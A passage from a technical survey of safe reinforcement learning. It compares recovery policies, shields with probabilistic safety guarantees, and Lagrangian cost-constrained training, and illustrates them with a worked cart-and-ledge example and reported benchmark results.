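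Without relabelling, the system stores the step as "at d = 3, brake, reward 0", which contains no information about driving. The estimate for driving stays at 4, so the task policy proposes driving on every approach and the cart never reaches the station. With relabelling, the system stores "at d = 3, drive, reward 0". If the task critic values the stopped cart at 0 and moves its estimate halfway to the observed result each time, the value of driving falls from 4 to 2 and then to 1. The branch then has the higher value, so the cart turns off to the station on the third approach.

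Thananjeyan and colleagues tested relabelling by removing it on Object Extraction. Without it, the robot rarely completed the task. This fits their explanation that a task policy trained on executed actions cannot connect the actions it proposes with the results, so it keeps proposing the same ones.

The safety critic and the recovery policy learn from a separate memory of the executed actions. If the safety critic used the relabelled record, it would learn that driving at d = 3 leads to a safe stop, and the switch would no longer intervene.

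Relabelling is consistent with off-policy learning, as Daneshmand and colleagues acknowledge. Q-learning updates its estimate for an action from the reward and the next state, whichever policy chose the action. The records only have to be correct for the environment in which the task policy acts, and in the altered environment, proposing to drive results in braking. However, the altered environment changes whenever the safety critic or the recovery policy changes, and the memory still contains records from earlier versions.

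### Relying on rescue

In the altered environment, all rejected actions in a given state have the same value, which is the value of being rescued there. Suppose the recovery policy steers the cart onto the side branch at d = 3 instead of braking. Proposing to drive then earns two points, the same as proposing the branch, so the task policy has no reason to learn to turn off by itself. This does no harm while every rescue works, but if a blurred camera image hides the ledge on one approach in five, the cart goes over whenever the task policy proposes to drive on one of those approaches.

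Rescue can also prevent the task policy from making progress. Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that has to reach a target behind an obstacle. The task policy moves it towards the target and into the zone where the recovery policy takes over. The recovery policy then moves it back out, and the cycle repeats at the border of the zone. Wang and colleagues call this the adversarial phenomenon. If the robot is between the obstacle and the target, both policies move it towards the target.

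The task policy could in principle learn to go around the obstacle, since oscillating at the border earns it little reward. But Wang and colleagues found that robots still got stuck after training had converged. Their safety critic may have contributed, because they trained it on a policy that acts at random. This makes cautious actions look more dangerous than they are, so the recovery zone covers more of the useful routes.

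Their remedy is an auxiliary reward that encourages the task policy to propose what the recovery policy would do:

b(s,a) = α·f(risk of s)·k(a, a_rec).

Here α sets the size of the reward, f rises from 0 to 1 with the risk of the state, and k is highest when the proposed action equals the recovery action. In the simplest version, f is 1 when the risk is above a threshold and 0 when it is below, so the reward applies only in dangerous states. Wang and colleagues prove that as α grows without limit, the action with the highest immediate reward in such a state becomes the recovery action. In their robot navigation tests, the auxiliary reward significantly reduced violations and improved the ratio of reward to cost.

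However, the proof covers only one step. If k is positive, the robot earns a bonus for every step in the dangerous zone on which its proposal matches the recovery action, and none outside the zone. Over a longer run, a task policy could therefore collect more by returning to the zone repeatedly. A large α makes it attractive to enter a dangerous state as well as to choose the right action there.

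### Giving rejected actions no value

Goodall and Belardinelli agree that a task policy can get stuck proposing unsafe actions with high estimated rewards, and they say that relabelling does not solve this. RECREG therefore never credits a rejected action with the result of the rescue. Its safety-aware Bellman operator, which defines the training target for the task policy's values, is

(B_safe Q)(s,a) = E[r + γ·max Q(s′,a′)] if the system allows a in s,
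(B_safe Q)(s,a) = 0 if the system rejects it,

where the maximum is over the next action a′. When the system rejects a proposal, it first updates the value of the rejected action towards 0. It then executes the recovery action and updates that action's value with the observed result, so a single step can teach the task policy about two actions.

This operator is a contraction if the rewards lie between 0 and some maximum and γ is below 1. Goodall and Belardinelli show that its only solution is the best possible value under the restrictions on actions. The rewards must be non-negative. Suppose that the cart instead loses one point per step until it reaches the station, and the branch takes two steps. Taking the branch is then worth −2 and a rejected proposal 0, so the task policy learns to propose driving. Adding one point to every reward would satisfy this requirement, but the rewards would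 all be 0, and the cart would have no reason to reach the station. Giving rejected actions a value below the worst possible return would avoid both problems.

In MediaStreaming, one of the tasks on which Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG, the average return was −21.4. Its rewards therefore cannot all be non-negative, and the convergence proof does not apply to the task in that form. The system can also mistakenly reject a safe action early in training. The action's value then falls towards 0, and the task policy will later try it again only through random exploration.

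SAILR, a method by Wagener and colleagues, treats the backup policy's first intervention as the end of the run. It records the task policy's rejected action as the last one, with a reward of −1 and no reward afterwards. The backup policy still brings the robot to safety, but the task policy doesn't learn from anything that happens after the handover.

The table gives the undiscounted value that each treatment eventually assigns to proposing to drive at d = 3. Turning onto the branch is worth 2 under every treatment.

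| Treatment of the rejected proposal | If the recovery policy brakes | If the recovery policy takes the branch |
|---|---|---|
| No relabelling | 4 (never corrected) | 4 (never corrected) |
| Relabelling | 0 | 2 |
| RECREG | 0 | 0 |
| SAILR | −1 | −1 |

Relabelling alone gets the cart to the station when rescue is unhelpful, which is consistent with the Object Extraction ablation. It does not discourage the unsafe proposal when rescue is as good as the task policy's own best action, whereas RECREG and SAILR discourage it in both cases. On a track without the branch, though, braking is worth 0, and only SAILR's penalty gives the task policy an incentive to brake.

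### The bias in on-policy learning

Thananjeyan and colleagues say that any reinforcement learning algorithm could train the task policy. They use soft actor-critic, which is off-policy. Daneshmand and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm, and on-policy training depends on which policy chose each action.

PPO belongs to the policy-gradient methods, which adjust the parameters θ of a policy π_θ in the direction that raises the expected return. If R is the return of a run, that direction is

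E[R·Σ ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)],

where the sum is over all steps of the run. Each term ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) is the change in θ that makes action a_t more likely in state s_t. Multiplying by R gives more weight to the actions in successful runs. The formula assumes that π_θ chose every action, and this is false when a recovery policy has acted on some of the steps.

Take a task policy with a single parameter p, its probability of driving in any state, and let the recovery policy control the cart whenever d is 3 or less. One run starts at d = 5. The task policy drives twice, earning two points, and the recovery policy then brakes three times. The probability of the task policy's choices is p², and the derivative of its logarithm is 2/p, or 2.2 when p is 0.9. If the algorithm attributes the braking to the task policy as well, it uses the probability p²(1 − p)³ instead, and the derivative becomes

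2/p − 3/(1 − p) = 2.2 − 30 = −27.8.

The run earned points because the cart drove, yet the update makes driving less likely. In practice, PPO multiplies each term by an estimated advantage in reward, not by the whole return. If the recovery policy were deterministic and the critic exact, the false terms would average to zero, but the critic is a learned estimate.

SafeExplorer's remedy is to include only the steps that the task policy controlled:

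∇J_mix = E[R·Σ ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)], summed over steps with s_t in the safe region.

J_mix is the expected return with the recovery policy in place. The return R still covers the whole run, so training credits or penalises the task policy for what its actions lead to during recovery.

To prove this, Daneshmand and colleagues write the probability of a run as a product of four factors: the probability of the starting state, the task policy's probabilities inside the safe region, the recovery policy's probabilities outside it, and the environment's transition probabilities. Only the task policy's factor depends on θ. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to θ removes the other three terms. The calculation does not use the recovery policy's probabilities, so it works even if that policy always gives the same action in a given state.

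The usual correction for data from another policy is importance sampling, which weights each step by the ratio

(probability of the action under the task policy) / (probability under the policy that acted).

For continuous actions, such as motor forces, these probabilities are densities. A deterministic recovery policy puts all its probability on a single force, so it has no density and the ratio is undefined, which capping cannot fix. Even with a random recovery policy, Daneshmand and colleagues show that weighting each step in this way generally gives a biased estimate of ∇J_mix. They measured a variance up to 13 orders of magnitude higher than that of their own estimate. A version with weights capped at 10 lost 40% of the reward on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

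The theorem requires the handover to depend on the state alone. In Recovery RL it also depends on the proposed action, so changing θ changes how often the recovery policy acts. Leaving the overridden steps out of the gradient would ignore this effect. A policy gradient for Recovery RL should use the proposed action on every step, because the proposal is the task policy's action in the altered environment. This relabelling gives an unbiased gradient as long as the switch and the recovery policy stay fixed during the update.

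If only the state triggers the handover, relabelled steps add noise to the basic gradient but no bias, provided the proposals come from the current policy. This is because an overridden proposal has no effect on what follows. With p = 0.9, the terms for an overridden proposal are 1/0.9 for driving and −1/0.1 for braking, and their average is 0.9 × (1/0.9) − 0.1 × (1/0.1) = 0. Daneshmand and colleagues describe relabelling as a source of bias in on-policy learning, which therefore seems too broad. The bias in the example above came from crediting the task policy with the recovery policy's action.

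A correct gradient was not enough for good performance. Daneshmand and colleagues added the components of their method one at a time, starting from a version that treats recovery steps as the task policy's own. That version earned a competitive or higher reward on two of the three robots, HalfCheetah (a simulated two-legged runner) and Go1, but fell several times as often as the complete method. When they left the recovery steps out of the gradient and changed nothing else, the reward on HalfCheetah fell to 1,982, the lowest of all the versions. They attribute this drop to sparse and inaccurate training signals near the border of the safe region.

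The method replaces the critic's estimates during recovery with a formula. If the system is deterministic and the robot returns to the safe region after k steps, the value at the handover is γ^k times the value at the point of return, because the method counts no reward during recovery. If the robot falls, the value is the discounted penalty for the fall. This change raised the reward on HalfCheetah to 3,870 over five runs, but the same version earned only 2,608 in a batch of ten runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

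The formula also reduces the value at the handover more when recovery takes longer. On Ant, the average recovery lasts 159 steps, so with γ = 0.99 the value at the handover is only about 20% of the value at the point of return. This gives the task policy an incentive to stay inside the region.

### Removing the recovery policy

A task policy that has always had a recovery policy behind it may be unsafe alone. Wagener and colleagues designed SAILR so that the task policy stays safe after the recovery policy is removed. In every state, at least one action passes the advantage rule, so the best policy in SAILR's altered environment never triggers an intervention. An absolute threshold lacks this guarantee because it can reject every action in an irrecoverable state. The task policy might then learn to enter such states if the rewards collected on the way outweigh the single penalty at the end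 of the run.

Training rarely finds the best policy, so the guarantee includes a term for the shortfall. If the learned policy's return in the altered environment is within ε of the best, its risk without rescue exceeds the earlier bound by at most ε. This condition is demanding because returns can be large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, they can reach 100, and guaranteeing less than 0.05 extra risk requires a return within 0.05 of the best. Training for safety can also reduce reward. If a better policy would trigger the rule with probability P, weighted towards early steps, the learned policy may earn up to 2P/(1 − γ) + ε less, which is 2 + ε points for P = 0.01.

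SafeExplorer has a bound on the difference in return with and without the recovery policy:

|J − J_mix| ≤ 2·r_max·β/(1 − γ)².

J is the task policy's expected return when it acts alone, r_max is the largest possible size of a reward, and β is the discounted share of time that the task policy alone would spend outside the safe region. Inside the region, the task policy acts with or without the recovery policy, so only time outside can cause a difference in return. As training widens the region, β tends to fall. If the region covered every state the robot could reach, β would be 0, but the recovery policy would never act.

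With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, a β of 0.001 allows returns to differ by up to 20 points. At 0.01, the bound is 200, the largest difference any two returns could have. For a robot that starts inside the region, β is at most the per-step chance of leaving it, divided by 1 − γ. To guarantee a β below 0.01 this way, that chance must be below one in ten thousand. Nobody can measure β during training, because the task policy never acts alone, so Daneshmand and colleagues monitor how often the recovery policy takes over. They also point out that the bound applies to return and does not limit the number of falls.

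An imitation term, added to reduce falls, makes the task policy more likely to choose the recovery policy's actions outside the region. Unlike the auxiliary reward of Wang and colleagues, the term uses only successful recoveries. This restriction matters on Ant, where the recovery policy completed between 70% and 91% of recoveries in a replay test, compared with 97% to 100% on the other robots. The imitation term raised the reward by 2,524 points on Ant and by 1,036 on Go1, a simulated version of a commercial four-legged robot.

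Daneshmand and colleagues then switched the recovery policy off and tested the trained task policies alone. On Ant, the complete method earned a reward of 3,124 with 90 falls. The next-best version earned 1,215 with 460 falls, and ordinary PPO, which had never had a recovery policy, earned 299 with 939 falls. The imitation term seems to account for most of the gain on Ant. On HalfCheetah, the differences between the leading versions were within the variation between runs. On Go1, the complete method again earned the most but did worse than it had with the recovery policy on. The recovery policy was still acting on about 5% of steps at the end of training on Go1, and Daneshmand and colleagues recommend keeping it as a permanent fallback.

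## Shields: overrides that come with a guarantee

The switch in Recovery RL works only as well as its learned risk estimate, and nobody can say in advance how wrong that estimate may be. A shield replaces every proposed action that it cannot prove safe. The proof rests on assumptions, such as an accurate model of the machine or a backup controller that reliably stops it. Shields differ mainly in how much the designer has to know about these things before the agent takes its first step.

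### Working out the safe actions in advance

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). They build a shield from a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment, which is a simplified model that contains only the behaviour that matters for safety. The specification is a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "the cart is never over the ledge".

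A rule can also depend on the past. In Seaquest, a single screen image does not show whether the submarine is still within its 30-step limit for surfacing with a diver. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore add a small automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, that counts the steps since the pick-up. When the game and the automaton are combined, breaking the rule means entering a forbidden state, so a violation cost of 0 or 1 can express it. But the combined system has about 30 times as many states as the game alone.

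An algorithm then finds which actions are safe in each state. The standard one works backwards from the violations. For the cart, it first removes the state in which the cart is over the ledge. It then removes every state whose actions all lead to a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The second pass removes d = 0 for a cart that is still rolling. The third removes d = 1 unless the cart has already done two braking steps, and the fourth removes d = 2 at full speed. The fifth removes nothing, because a cart at d = 3 can still brake in time. The shield permits any action that leads to a remaining state, so it allows both driving and braking at d = 4 or more, but only braking at d = 3.

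If the abstraction is correct, the system never breaks the specification, even on the first step of training and whatever the task policy proposes. The shield also allows every action that is safe according to the abstraction. But it has to guard against every possible outcome, however unlikely. If wet rails sometimes lengthen braking to four steps, the abstraction must include that case, so the shield brakes at d = 4 even in dry weather. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that classical shields suit only known environments or simple specifications. Later "probabilistic" shields tolerate a small risk, but the designer has to know the actual transition probabilities.

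*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) adds that the classical method works only for discrete states and actions. Dividing a continuous system into cells soon becomes impractical because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, four variables give 100 million cells and six give a trillion.

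### Checking one action at a time

Bastani's model predictive shielding computes nothing in advance and checks only the action that the task policy has just proposed. It needs a backup policy and a simulator of the machine. The shield simulates the proposed action for one step and then the backup policy for up to N steps. If the simulated machine stays safe and reaches a safe equilibrium, such as a standstill, the real machine executes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

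Suppose N is 3 and the backup policy always brakes. At d = 4, the simulated cart drives to d = 3 and then stops on the last cell, so the shield accepts driving. At d = 3, the simulated cart drives to d = 2 and goes over the ledge on the third braking step, so the shield rejects driving and the cart brakes. The shield doesn't have to check whether braking will stop the cart before the ledge, because the simulation at d = 4 already showed that it will.

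The safety proof generalises this step. Every accepted action leads to a state from which the backup policy can reach safety, and the backup policy only moves through such states. A machine that starts in one of them therefore never reaches an unsafe state. Only the backup policy needs analysis, so the task policy can be any neural network. The check that Yun and colleagues run before each action, described in the section on training the recovery policy, works the same way.

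N affects how restrictive the shield is. With N = 2, the simulation ends before the cart has stopped, so the shield rejects driving even a hundred cells from the ledge. The proof also requires the simulator to be exact, and the basic method assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result.

### Recovery that makes progress

A backup policy that only looks for the nearest standstill can get in the way of the task. Banerjee and colleagues describe a robot with an obstacle between it and its goal. When the task policy heads for the obstacle, the backup policy brings the robot to a halt, although it could have steered around. They call the resulting loss recovery regret:

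E[I(s)·(V*(s) − Q*(s, a_backup))].

I(s) is 1 if the backup policy takes over in state s and 0 otherwise. V*(s) is the best return available from s, and Q*(s, a_backup) is the return if the system takes the backup action and then acts optimally. The average is over the states the system visits, with more weight on early ones. On the track with a side branch at d = 3, turning off is worth two points and braking is worth nothing. If those are the only safe options, each takeover there has a regret of 2.

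Dynamic model predictive shielding keeps the check and changes what happens after a rejection. A planner searches for the actions a₀ to a_n that maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(n−1)·r_(n−1) + γ^n·Q(s_n, a_n),

subject to the condition that the backup policy could still reach safety from every state along the way. The system executes the first action of the plan, and plans again if the task policy's next proposal also fails the check. If the planner finds nothing, the ordinary backup policy acts. At d = 3, the planner discards driving because d = 2 is irrecoverable, compares braking with the branch, and takes the branch.

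The last term, Q, is the task policy's value estimate for rewards beyond the end of the plan. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, two routes around an obstacle look equally good within the planning distance, but one later crosses a puddle that reduces the reward. Only Q distinguishes them. If the estimate is wrong, the robot may go through the puddle, but it still cannot take an unsafe route, because the recoverability condition does not use Q.

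After an intervention, the task policy learns from both the rejected proposal, which the system stores with a large penalty, and the planned action, which it stores with the reward that followed. Banerjee and colleagues prove a bound on the recovery regret that shrinks exponentially as the plan gets longer. The computation needed for planning also grows exponentially. With five candidate actions per step, there are 3,125 plans of five steps and nearly ten million of ten steps. They report that a fairly short plan is enough in practice.

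Across 13 benchmarks, Banerjee and colleagues' method used the shield 76% less often than ordinary model predictive shielding, the next best method, and earned 29% higher returns after training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall (2026) ran both methods five times on each of ten control tasks. The planner raised the average return in six tasks, lowered it in one and made no difference in three. The largest gains came in tasks with obstacles. In one, the return rose from −1.8 to 20.2, although the planner's results varied widely between runs. This fits Banerjee and colleagues' explanation, since stopping reduces the return most when an obstacle is in the way.

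### Learning the dynamics with Gaussian processes

Goodall's own method does not need an exact simulator. The system learns how the machine moves while it practises, and the shield allows for what the system has not yet learned. The designer still supplies a backup controller and an invariant set, a region the machine never leaves while the backup controller is in charge, as long as disturbances stay within known limits. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, the backup controller pushes in proportion to how far the position, angle and speeds are from upright balance, and the invariant set is a region around that balance point.

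A Gaussian process is a statistical model that attaches a variance to each prediction. The variance is small near recorded examples and large far from them. Goodall trains one for each state variable to predict its change over the next step. To check a proposal, the shield starts from the measured state and its measurement error. It predicts the distribution of states after the proposed action, then after each of up to N steps under the backup controller. The exact distributions have no simple formula, so the shield replaces each one with a normal distribution that has the same mean μ and covariance Σ. The uncertainty set for that step is the ellipsoid of all states x with

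(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ z².

The shield accepts the action if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe region and the last one lies inside the invariant set. For a limit on a single variable, this means μ plus or minus z standard deviations must stay within the limit.

The pole must not tilt by more than 0.21 radians, about 12 degrees. Suppose the model predicts a tilt of 0.15 and z is 3.7. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the ellipsoid reaches 0.187, so the action passes. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it reaches 0.224, and the backup controller takes over. More data about that region would reduce the standard deviation and might allow the same action.

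Goodall sets z from the formula Φ(z) = 1 − ε_t, where Φ is the cumulative distribution of one normal variable and ε_t is the risk allowed on step t. For ε_t = 0.0001, z is about 3.7. The formula makes z too small for a whole ellipsoid. With the pole's four state variables, an ellipsoid of that size contains only about 99.2% of the distribution, and z would have to be about 4.9 to contain 99.99%. The formula is correct for a single flat boundary, so the actual shortfall depends on how many limits are close.

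Goodall calls a policy ε-safe if, from every starting state, it has a probability of at least 1 − ε of staying safe for the whole run. According to the main theorem, the shielded policy is ε-safe if the run starts in the invariant set, the backup controller keeps the machine there, and the step risks ε_t add up to ε. The proof follows the one for model predictive shielding, except that each accepted action adds a risk of up to ε_t that the backup controller will fail to return the machine to the invariant set. An ε_t of 0.0001 therefore gives at least a 98% chance of staying safe over 200 steps and at least 90% over 1,000. Goodall publishes these bounds, although the paper gives ε_t as 0.00001 in places.

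A second theorem connects the ellipsoids to these step risks. It holds with high probability if the model's errors stay within a set multiple of its estimated uncertainty and the true distributions are close to normal. Goodall tested for normality with 5,000 samples per step. The predictions for the pole mostly passed, but in the first obstacle task 13 of 21 steps failed, nearly all because the distribution was skewed. Goodall considers the deviations negligible overall and suspects that the sampling method caused some of them. A test on that many samples detects even slight skew, so the failures do not show how far the real risk exceeds ε_t.

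The condition on the model's errors matters more in practice. Early in training the model had too little data to meet it, and Goodall reports violations during that period. The guarantee starts once the uncertainty estimates are reliable, which is too late for a machine that cannot be allowed even one accident.

The alternative to ellipsoids is to sample possible futures and accept the action only if all of them are safe. An action with a risk of ε_t passes K such tests with probability (1 − ε_t)^K. Getting that probability below 1% for ε_t = 0.0001 would take about 46,000 sampled runs per decision. The time needed to compute the ellipsoids does not depend on ε_t. For the pole, with N = 20 and a thousand recorded steps, a check took 1.7 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for only 5,000 sampled runs. Even 1.7 seconds is much too slow for a real pole, which needs corrections many times a second.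 Computing time grows roughly in proportion to N, and for exact Gaussian processes it grows with the cube of the number of recorded steps, though approximations reduce this. Goodall expects difficulty with more than about 20 state variables.

By the end of training, the shielded system had no violations in any of the ten tasks. In seven of them, it earned the highest or joint-highest return of the methods without violations. This is a good result because both versions of model predictive shielding had the advantage of exact models and no noise. In one variant of the pole task, however, the planning version of model predictive shielding earned 65 points and Goodall's method earned 31.

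The tenth task, Hopper, shows how much a shield depends on its backup controller. A simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables has to hop forward. Goodall could find only a tiny invariant set for it, so the shield classified almost every state as irrecoverable and intervened at every step. The robot stayed perfectly safe and collected the full reward for not falling, but it stood still for 1,000 steps.

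### RECREG's guarantee

In RECREG, the backup is a learned recovery policy, trained with eventual discounting to minimise the probability of a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli define a probabilistic safe set for each action a. This set contains the states from which taking a and then following the recovery policy keeps the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state below ε_t. The shield executes the task policy's proposed action if the current state is in that action's safe set. Otherwise, the recovery policy acts.

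The limits ε₀, ε₁, ε₂, … are risk budgets for the individual steps, and they may add up to at most ε. By the theorem, the probability of a violation over the whole run is then at most ε if the recovery policy's risk from the starting state is below ε.

To prove this, Goodall and Belardinelli look at the last step t at which the task policy acted. If it never acted, the recovery policy controlled the whole run, and its risk is below ε by assumption. Otherwise, the shield checked at step t that the risk from then on was below ε_t. They bound the risk before step t by the sum of the earlier budgets, so the total stays within ε.

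The guarantee does not depend on how the task policy chooses actions, because every proposed action must pass the same check. It holds even if the task policy always proposes the most dangerous action, and it continues to hold while training changes the task policy. The recovery policy does not have to be optimal either. A weaker one has smaller safe sets, so the shield intervenes more often, but this adds no risk.

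However, the proof leaves out the risk that the recovery policy adds before step t. Suppose that ε is 0.05, that each of 100 steps has a budget of 0.0005, and that even the recovery policy has a 4% chance of a violation on the first step but none afterwards. The conditions of the theorem hold. The shield rejects the first proposal, and 4% of runs fail. In the rest, the task policy can take a risk of almost 0.0005 on each of the remaining 99 steps, which brings the total risk to about 8.6%, above the intended 5%. The bound is correct if the recovery policy's starting risk and all the step budgets add up to no more than ε. When recovery from the starting state is certain to succeed, the budgets can use the whole of ε.

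### Spending the risk budget

For ε = 0.05 and a run of 100 steps, equal shares give each step 0.0005. A run without a fixed end needs budgets that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest

ε_t = 6ε / ((t + 1)²·π²),

which adds up to exactly ε because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6.

| Step | Equal shares over 100 steps | Shrinking series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0304 |
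| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.0076 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.000003 |

The series allots 61% of the permitted risk to the first step, and from the eighth step onwards it is stricter than equal shares. Both are a problem for a machine that is always slightly at risk. If the recovery policy has a risk of 0.001 everywhere and no action has a lower risk, equal shares reject every proposal from the start, and the series rejects every proposal from the sixth step. The advantage rule of Wagener and colleagues avoids this problem.

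Goodall and Belardinelli describe a running budget, which is less conservative than equal shares. After each step, the system subtracts only the action's immediate risk, because the next check will count the future risk. It then divides the remainder by the probability that the step caused no violation. With a budget of 0.05 and an immediate risk of 0.01, the remaining 0.04 applies to the 99% of runs without a violation, so the budget for the rest of the run is 0.04/0.99, or about 0.0404.

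### Three ways to compute the safe set

To apply the theorem, the shield has to determine whether a state is in the safe set. RECREG has three modes for this, none of which requires knowledge of the rewards.

| Mode | What it assumes | How it finds the risk | When the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | All transition probabilities are known | Calculates it before training | From the first step |
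| Model-based | Dangers show within H* steps, and the data cover every state and action well | Estimates the probabilities by counting, then calculates the risk over H* steps | With high probability, once there are enough data |
| Model-free | Dangers show within H* steps, and training tries every action in every state without limit | Learns the risk directly from experience | In the limit of endless training |

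To allow for error, the model-based mode accepts an action only if its estimated risk is below the budget by a margin ε′. The number of visits the theorem requires to each state-action pair is proportional to (H*/ε′)² times the number of states. For 100 states, a horizon of ten steps and a margin of 0.0005, that is 40 billion visits to each pair, before multiplying by a constant and a logarithmic factor. This is a worst-case bound, and far less data may be enough in practice, but the theorem's guarantee then no longer applies.

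Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact mode with ProbShield, which they published with Hamel-De le Court in 2025. ProbShield also needs all transition probabilities. Its task policy chooses both an action and how much of the remaining risk budget each possible next state may use. For example, if the next stretch of track is wet with probability 0.1, the policy can save most of the budget for that case. The best policy under the overall limit ε therefore remains available, whereas RECREG's step budgets can exclude it. However, ProbShield's task policy has many more choices to learn.

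The table shows the return and the percentage of safe runs for ProbShield and all three modes of RECREG. The first two tasks are managing a media stream and crossing a bridge, and the other two are a grid world with bombs and a small version of Pacman.

| Task | Required safety | Exact | Model-based | Model-free | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaStreaming | 96% | −21.4; 95.1% | −22.9; 98.5% | −21.7; 96.1% | −26.0; 99.0% |
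| BridgeCrossing | 95% | 1.00; 100% | 1.00; 99.8% | 1.00; 99.8% | 0.93; 97.8% |
| ColourBombV2 | 99% | 26.3; 99.7% | 23.2; 99.6% | 26.5; 97.9% | 19.0; 98.5% |
| MiniPacman | 99% | 1.00; 99.7% | 0.06; 98.4% | 0.91; 89.4% | 0.97; 99.3% |

The exact mode earned higher returns than ProbShield in all four tasks. Each method missed the required safety level once, by no more than the reported uncertainty. On MediaStreaming, the exact mode also had more violations, so its higher return may partly reflect the greater risk. In the other three tasks, it was safer than ProbShield. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute ProbShield's lower returns to its large set of choices, which grows with the number of actions and possible next states.

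Not knowing the probabilities worsens results slightly in the first two tasks and considerably in MiniPacman, where the model-based mode stayed close to the required safety level but earned almost no reward, while the model-free mode earned a good return but broke the rules in about one run in ten. Goodall and Belardinelli say that RECREG misses its targets mainly in larger state spaces, where estimation and exploration are harder.

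### A certificate or an estimate

At each step, RECREG's model-free mode looks up a learned risk and compares it with a threshold, as Recovery RL does. A shield differs from a learned recovery rule in having a proof that bounds accidents under stated assumptions. If a shielded machine has more accidents than the bound allows, at least one of those assumptions is false, and the designer can examine them. By contrast, the critic on Thananjeyan and colleagues' surgical robot flagged none of the collisions, and no stated assumption had ruled out that failure. By this criterion, RECREG's exact mode is a shield, but its model-free mode becomes one only once its tables have converged, and the designer cannot tell when that has happened.

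Some of the assumptions behind recent shields are estimates. Goodall could not prove that the Hopper's invariant set was invariant, and instead required 256 simulated runs from each candidate set to stay inside it. A set that 1.8% of runs would leave would still pass this test about one time in a hundred. The test is therefore far too coarse to support a step risk of 0.0001, even though the theorem assumes that the set is certain to be invariant.

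The version of RECREG for camera images is even further from having a certificate. It uses DreamerV3, an existing system that learns to predict the consequences of actions in a compressed form. For each proposed action, the shield simulates 512 runs that begin with that action and continue with the recovery policy, and it hands over control if more than 1% of them contain a violation. The sample is too small for strict budgets, because an action with a risk of 0.0005 would produce no violation in 77% of such checks. The fixed 1% budget also gives up the overall guarantee, as Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge for any budget that the designer tunes freely. A bound on a probability is useful only below 1, but budgets of 0.01 add up to 270 over the 27,000 steps that an episode of Seaquest can last.

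SAILR, the method of Wagener and colleagues, has a safety bound that includes a term for estimation error. The bound is a guarantee only if we know how large that error can be, and for a neural network we usually don't.

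## Constrained optimisation: one policy with a cost limit

Constrained optimisation trains a single policy to earn as much reward as possible within a limit on cost. In its basic form, nothing corrects the policy's actions at run time, so the policy has to learn how much risk to take. Recovery policies and shields instead override a separate task policy when an action is too risky, and otherwise leave it free to pursue reward.

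### A penalty that adjusts itself

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π, J_C(π) its expected discounted violation cost, and B the limit on that cost. The Lagrangian combines them:

L(π,λ) = J(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − B), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the number of points of reward deducted per unit of cost. Suppose an opponent chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the cost is above the limit, the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the cost is within the limit, the lowest value of L the opponent can reach is J(π). The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return among those within the limit.

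In practice, an algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating

λ ← max(0, λ + K·(J_C(π) − B)),

where K sets the speed. The price rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while there is room to spare.

In the cart example, let p be the share of approaches on which the policy drives on from d = 3 and goes over the ledge. Each such approach earns four more points than braking. Without discounting, the Lagrangian is therefore 4p − λ·(p − B) plus a constant, and its slope in p is 4 − λ. Suppose the limit is one fall in ten approaches (B = 0.1), K is 5, and each round of training changes p by a tenth of the slope. Training starts with λ = 0 and p = 0.5.

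1. The share p is 0.4 above the limit, so λ rises by 5 × 0.4 to 2. Driving on still pays, and p rises by 0.1 × (4 − 2) to 0.7.
2. λ rises by 5 × 0.6 to 5. Driving on no longer pays, and p falls to 0.6.
3. λ rises by 5 × 0.5 to 7.5, and p falls to 0.25.

The two quantities balance at λ = 4 and p = 0.1. The best policy under this limit lets the cart fall on one approach in ten, because each fall earns four points and the limit allows falls at that rate.

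At λ = 0, the Lagrangian is J(π), which is the task policy's objective. For large λ it helps to divide by 1 + λ, which does not change the best policy. With u = λ/(1 + λ), and leaving out the constant, the objective becomes

(1 − u)·J(π) − u·J_C(π).

A λ of 9 gives weights of 0.1 on reward and 0.9 on cost, and a λ of 99 gives 0.01 and 0.99. As λ grows, the objective approaches −J_C(π), the recovery policy's objective, but at any finite λ reward still decides between equally safe policies. On the track with a side branch at d = 3, braking and taking the branch are equally safe, but taking the branch earns two points. A single policy trained with a high λ learns to take the branch, while training only on cost favours neither action.

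### Damping the swings

In the example, λ passes its correct value in round 2 but keeps rising until round 4, because the cart still falls too often. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain such swings with control theory. The ordinary update adds up past excesses, which engineers call integral control, and on its own it tends to overshoot. They add a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds to a rise in cost:

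λ = max(0, K_P·excess + K_I·(sum of excesses) + K_D·(rise in cost since the last round)).

The derivative term is zero when the cost falls, and the sum cannot drop below zero. The table continues the cart example and compares the ordinary update to one with an added proportional term (K_P = 5).

| Round | Falls, ordinary update | λ | Falls, proportional term added | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.00 | 50% | 4.00 |
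| 2 | 70% | 5.00 | 50% | 6.00 |
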